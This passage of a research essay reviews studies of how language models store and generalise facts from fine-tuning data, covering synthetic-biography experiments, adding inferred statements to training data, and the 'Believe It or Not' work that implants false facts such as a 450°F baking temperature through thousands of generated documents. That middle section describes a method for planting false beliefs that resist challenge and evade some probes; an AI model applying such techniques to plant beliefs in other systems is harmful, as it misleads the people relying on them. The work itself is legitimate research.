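The clearest evidence for the training-data view comes from models trained entirely on data the researchers wrote. In two earlier parts of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a network with 124 million parameters from scratch on short biographies of all the people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half.

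With one biography per person, the model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but could rarely answer the questions. The table shows how its accuracy changed when it was trained on the same facts in more forms.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on people not in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order of sentences | 41% |
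| Five, with the same wording but different orders of sentences | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order helped more than changing the wording, which seems to be because of how the model stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until just before it appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birthday who went to this university works for this company. That is enough to complete the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the name. With five varied biographies, the probes could predict nearly all the attributes before any of them appeared, so the model had linked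 each attribute directly to the person.

Larger models can store more facts, but that does not make each fact easier to use. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after training on each person's single biography 1,350 times, although it had plenty of room for the facts. The six attributes take about 47 bits per person, or under 5 million bits in total. Allen-Zhu and Li later estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give this one a capacity of almost 1.4 billion bits.

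But not every fact needs to appear in varied forms. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names, and then to have done the same for everyone else. This could explain why a model trained on the web can answer questions about facts it saw in only one form.

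Even a model trained on varied data may struggle to use a fact unless it first writes the fact down. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model trained on five varied biographies per person, which could recall nearly everyone's birth month. They fine-tuned it to say whether that month was even. After 10,000 examples, it was right 76 per cent of the time on people not in those examples, compared with 94 per cent when it could write down the month first. In another task, they gave each academic subject an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject. After 50,000 examples, accuracy was 54 per cent, barely above chance, but it was over 99 per cent when the model could name the subjects first.

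In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models could almost never name a person from their attributes unless some of the attributes came before the name in the training text. Models 5.5 times as large showed the same pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li also found such failures in GPT-4 and suggested that making models larger might not fix them. Newer models are much better at using facts without written steps, as the questions about atomic numbers show, but they differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides size.

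### Adding what the text implies

If presentation matters this much, researchers should be able to improve generalisation by rewriting the training data without adding facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions in both cases.

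One dataset described fictional celebrities, some of them only in sentences that began with the name. When asked to pick the name that matched a description, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong for these celebrities. It favoured names that had come at the end of sentences in training, regardless of the description. When the documents were in the prompt, the same model was nearly always right. It could therefore reverse the facts, but fine-tuning had not stored them in a form that allowed this.

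Lampinen and colleagues then asked a language model to write down what followed from the training documents, including rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that combined several documents. When they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, the model did about as well on the celebrities as it had with the documents in the prompt, and it did better on some other tests. The inferences contained no new information about the invented world, so the improvement came from stating what the documents had only implied.

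A harder dataset used nonsense words for 110 categories of animals and objects and for their properties. If "gruds" are a kind of "abme" and all abmes are "rony", the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, perhaps because other sentences supported the same association. The added inferences again helped, but questions about a category remained difficult when the training data gave only its parent category. The prompt hardly helped with these questions either, so the way fine-tuning stores facts cannot be the only problem.

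These experiments used essentially one model, so they cannot show whether a larger model would have needed the added inferences. They also don't show that giving a model information in the prompt always works better than fine-tuning on it. GPT-3.5 identified hidden cities when fine-tuned on thousands of distances, but essentially failed when given up to 200 distances in a prompt.

### Implanted facts in models of different sizes

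In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, then tested the models' behaviour and internal representations. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text.

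To measure generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks in which the false fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The model usually acted on the false fact. It also mostly maintained that the fact was true when told that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the fact over four turns. False facts that contradicted basic science were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

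A prompt could also get the original model to use a false fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models to accept facts from the prompt makes them hold those facts more firmly, but still less firmly than when they are trained on thousands of documents about one fact.

Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. As a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B specifically to tell implanted false facts from true ones. These probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. They may have partly detected how unusual the documents sounded, so identifying a fact as implanted does not necessarily mean that the model represented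 it as false.

Slocum and colleagues found an effect of variety similar to the one Allen-Zhu and Li had found. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a set in which every document paraphrased a single description. Greater variety barely changed how well the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it made the model much more likely to use the fact in indirect tasks. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect. A notice that the document was false weakened belief only in the least plausible facts.

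In a narrower experiment on size, Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On open questions about the facts, models of all sizes scored roughly the same, because even the small ones were close to the maximum. Larger models more often chose the false statement over the true one, and more often judged a description of the false world to be the more likely of two descriptions. The researchers report the effect of size only for these direct tests of belief, on which variety had made little difference. They do not report whether larger models applied the facts more widely or represented them more like real knowledge.

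The method may also explain part of the upward trend. Slocum and colleagues developed the method on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the strongest belief. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models showed a similar trend after training on invented conversations, but OpenAI has not published their sizes.

### Whether larger models need less variety

Supporters of the abstraction view can accept all these results and still argue that a larger model needs fewer or less varied examples to reach the same generalisation. Slocum and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models form stronger beliefs because they generalise better from small amounts of fine-tuning data. They did not test this explanation, because they fine-tuned every model on the full set of documents.

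The gradient calculation by Kazdan and colleagues also supports this reply, because a model needs fewer wordings if meaning accounts for a larger share of the gradient. That share seemed larger in more capable models, but those models may also have had better training data.

Some evidence counts against the strongest form of this reply, that a large enough model needs no variety at all. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, hardly learned to act on the chatbot descriptions from 300 identical copies. The 682-million-parameter model that failed on single biographies is weaker evidence, because it is small and was trained only on biographies. Web text would have given a model of the same size varied descriptions of many other people, which might have helped as the celebrities did.

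Testing the reply requires varying model size and variety of wording together. Allen-Zhu and Li varied both, but in their question-answering experiment they tried their largest model only with one biography per person. Slocum and colleagues varied the two in separate experiments. To test them together, researchers could take models of different sizes that had been trained on the same data, then train each on the same invented facts, with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 wordings of each fact. Every fact would appear 300 times, so that more variety did not also mean more training. For each combination of size and number of wordings, researchers would measure how often the model used the facts in new settings.

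A simple model of the results is

log-odds of success = a + b log₁₀ N + c log₁₀ n

where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of wordings, and a, b and c are constants to estimate. A model with ten times as many parameters could then reach the same success rate with 10^(b/c) times fewer wordings. If b = 1 and c = 2, that is about 3.2 times fewer, so ten wordings would do for the larger model what 32 do for the smaller one. The abstraction view predicts a large ratio. The training-data view predicts a ratio close to 1, because size would do little to replace variety. On the surface-form view, even 300 wordings should help mainly in settings that resemble them, so the test would need settings at several distances from the training text.

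A larger model may just be better at the task, so researchers would also have to measure how well each model uses the facts when they are given in the prompt. They should also check that each model has memorised the training sentences, and adjust the learning rate for each size because the best setting may differ. Repeating the probes of Allen-Zhu and Li would show how many wordings of each fact a model of each size must be trained on before a probe can read a person's attributes from the model's representation of the name alone. If larger models needed fewer wordings both for this and for correct answers, that would connect their behaviour to a change in how they represent facts.
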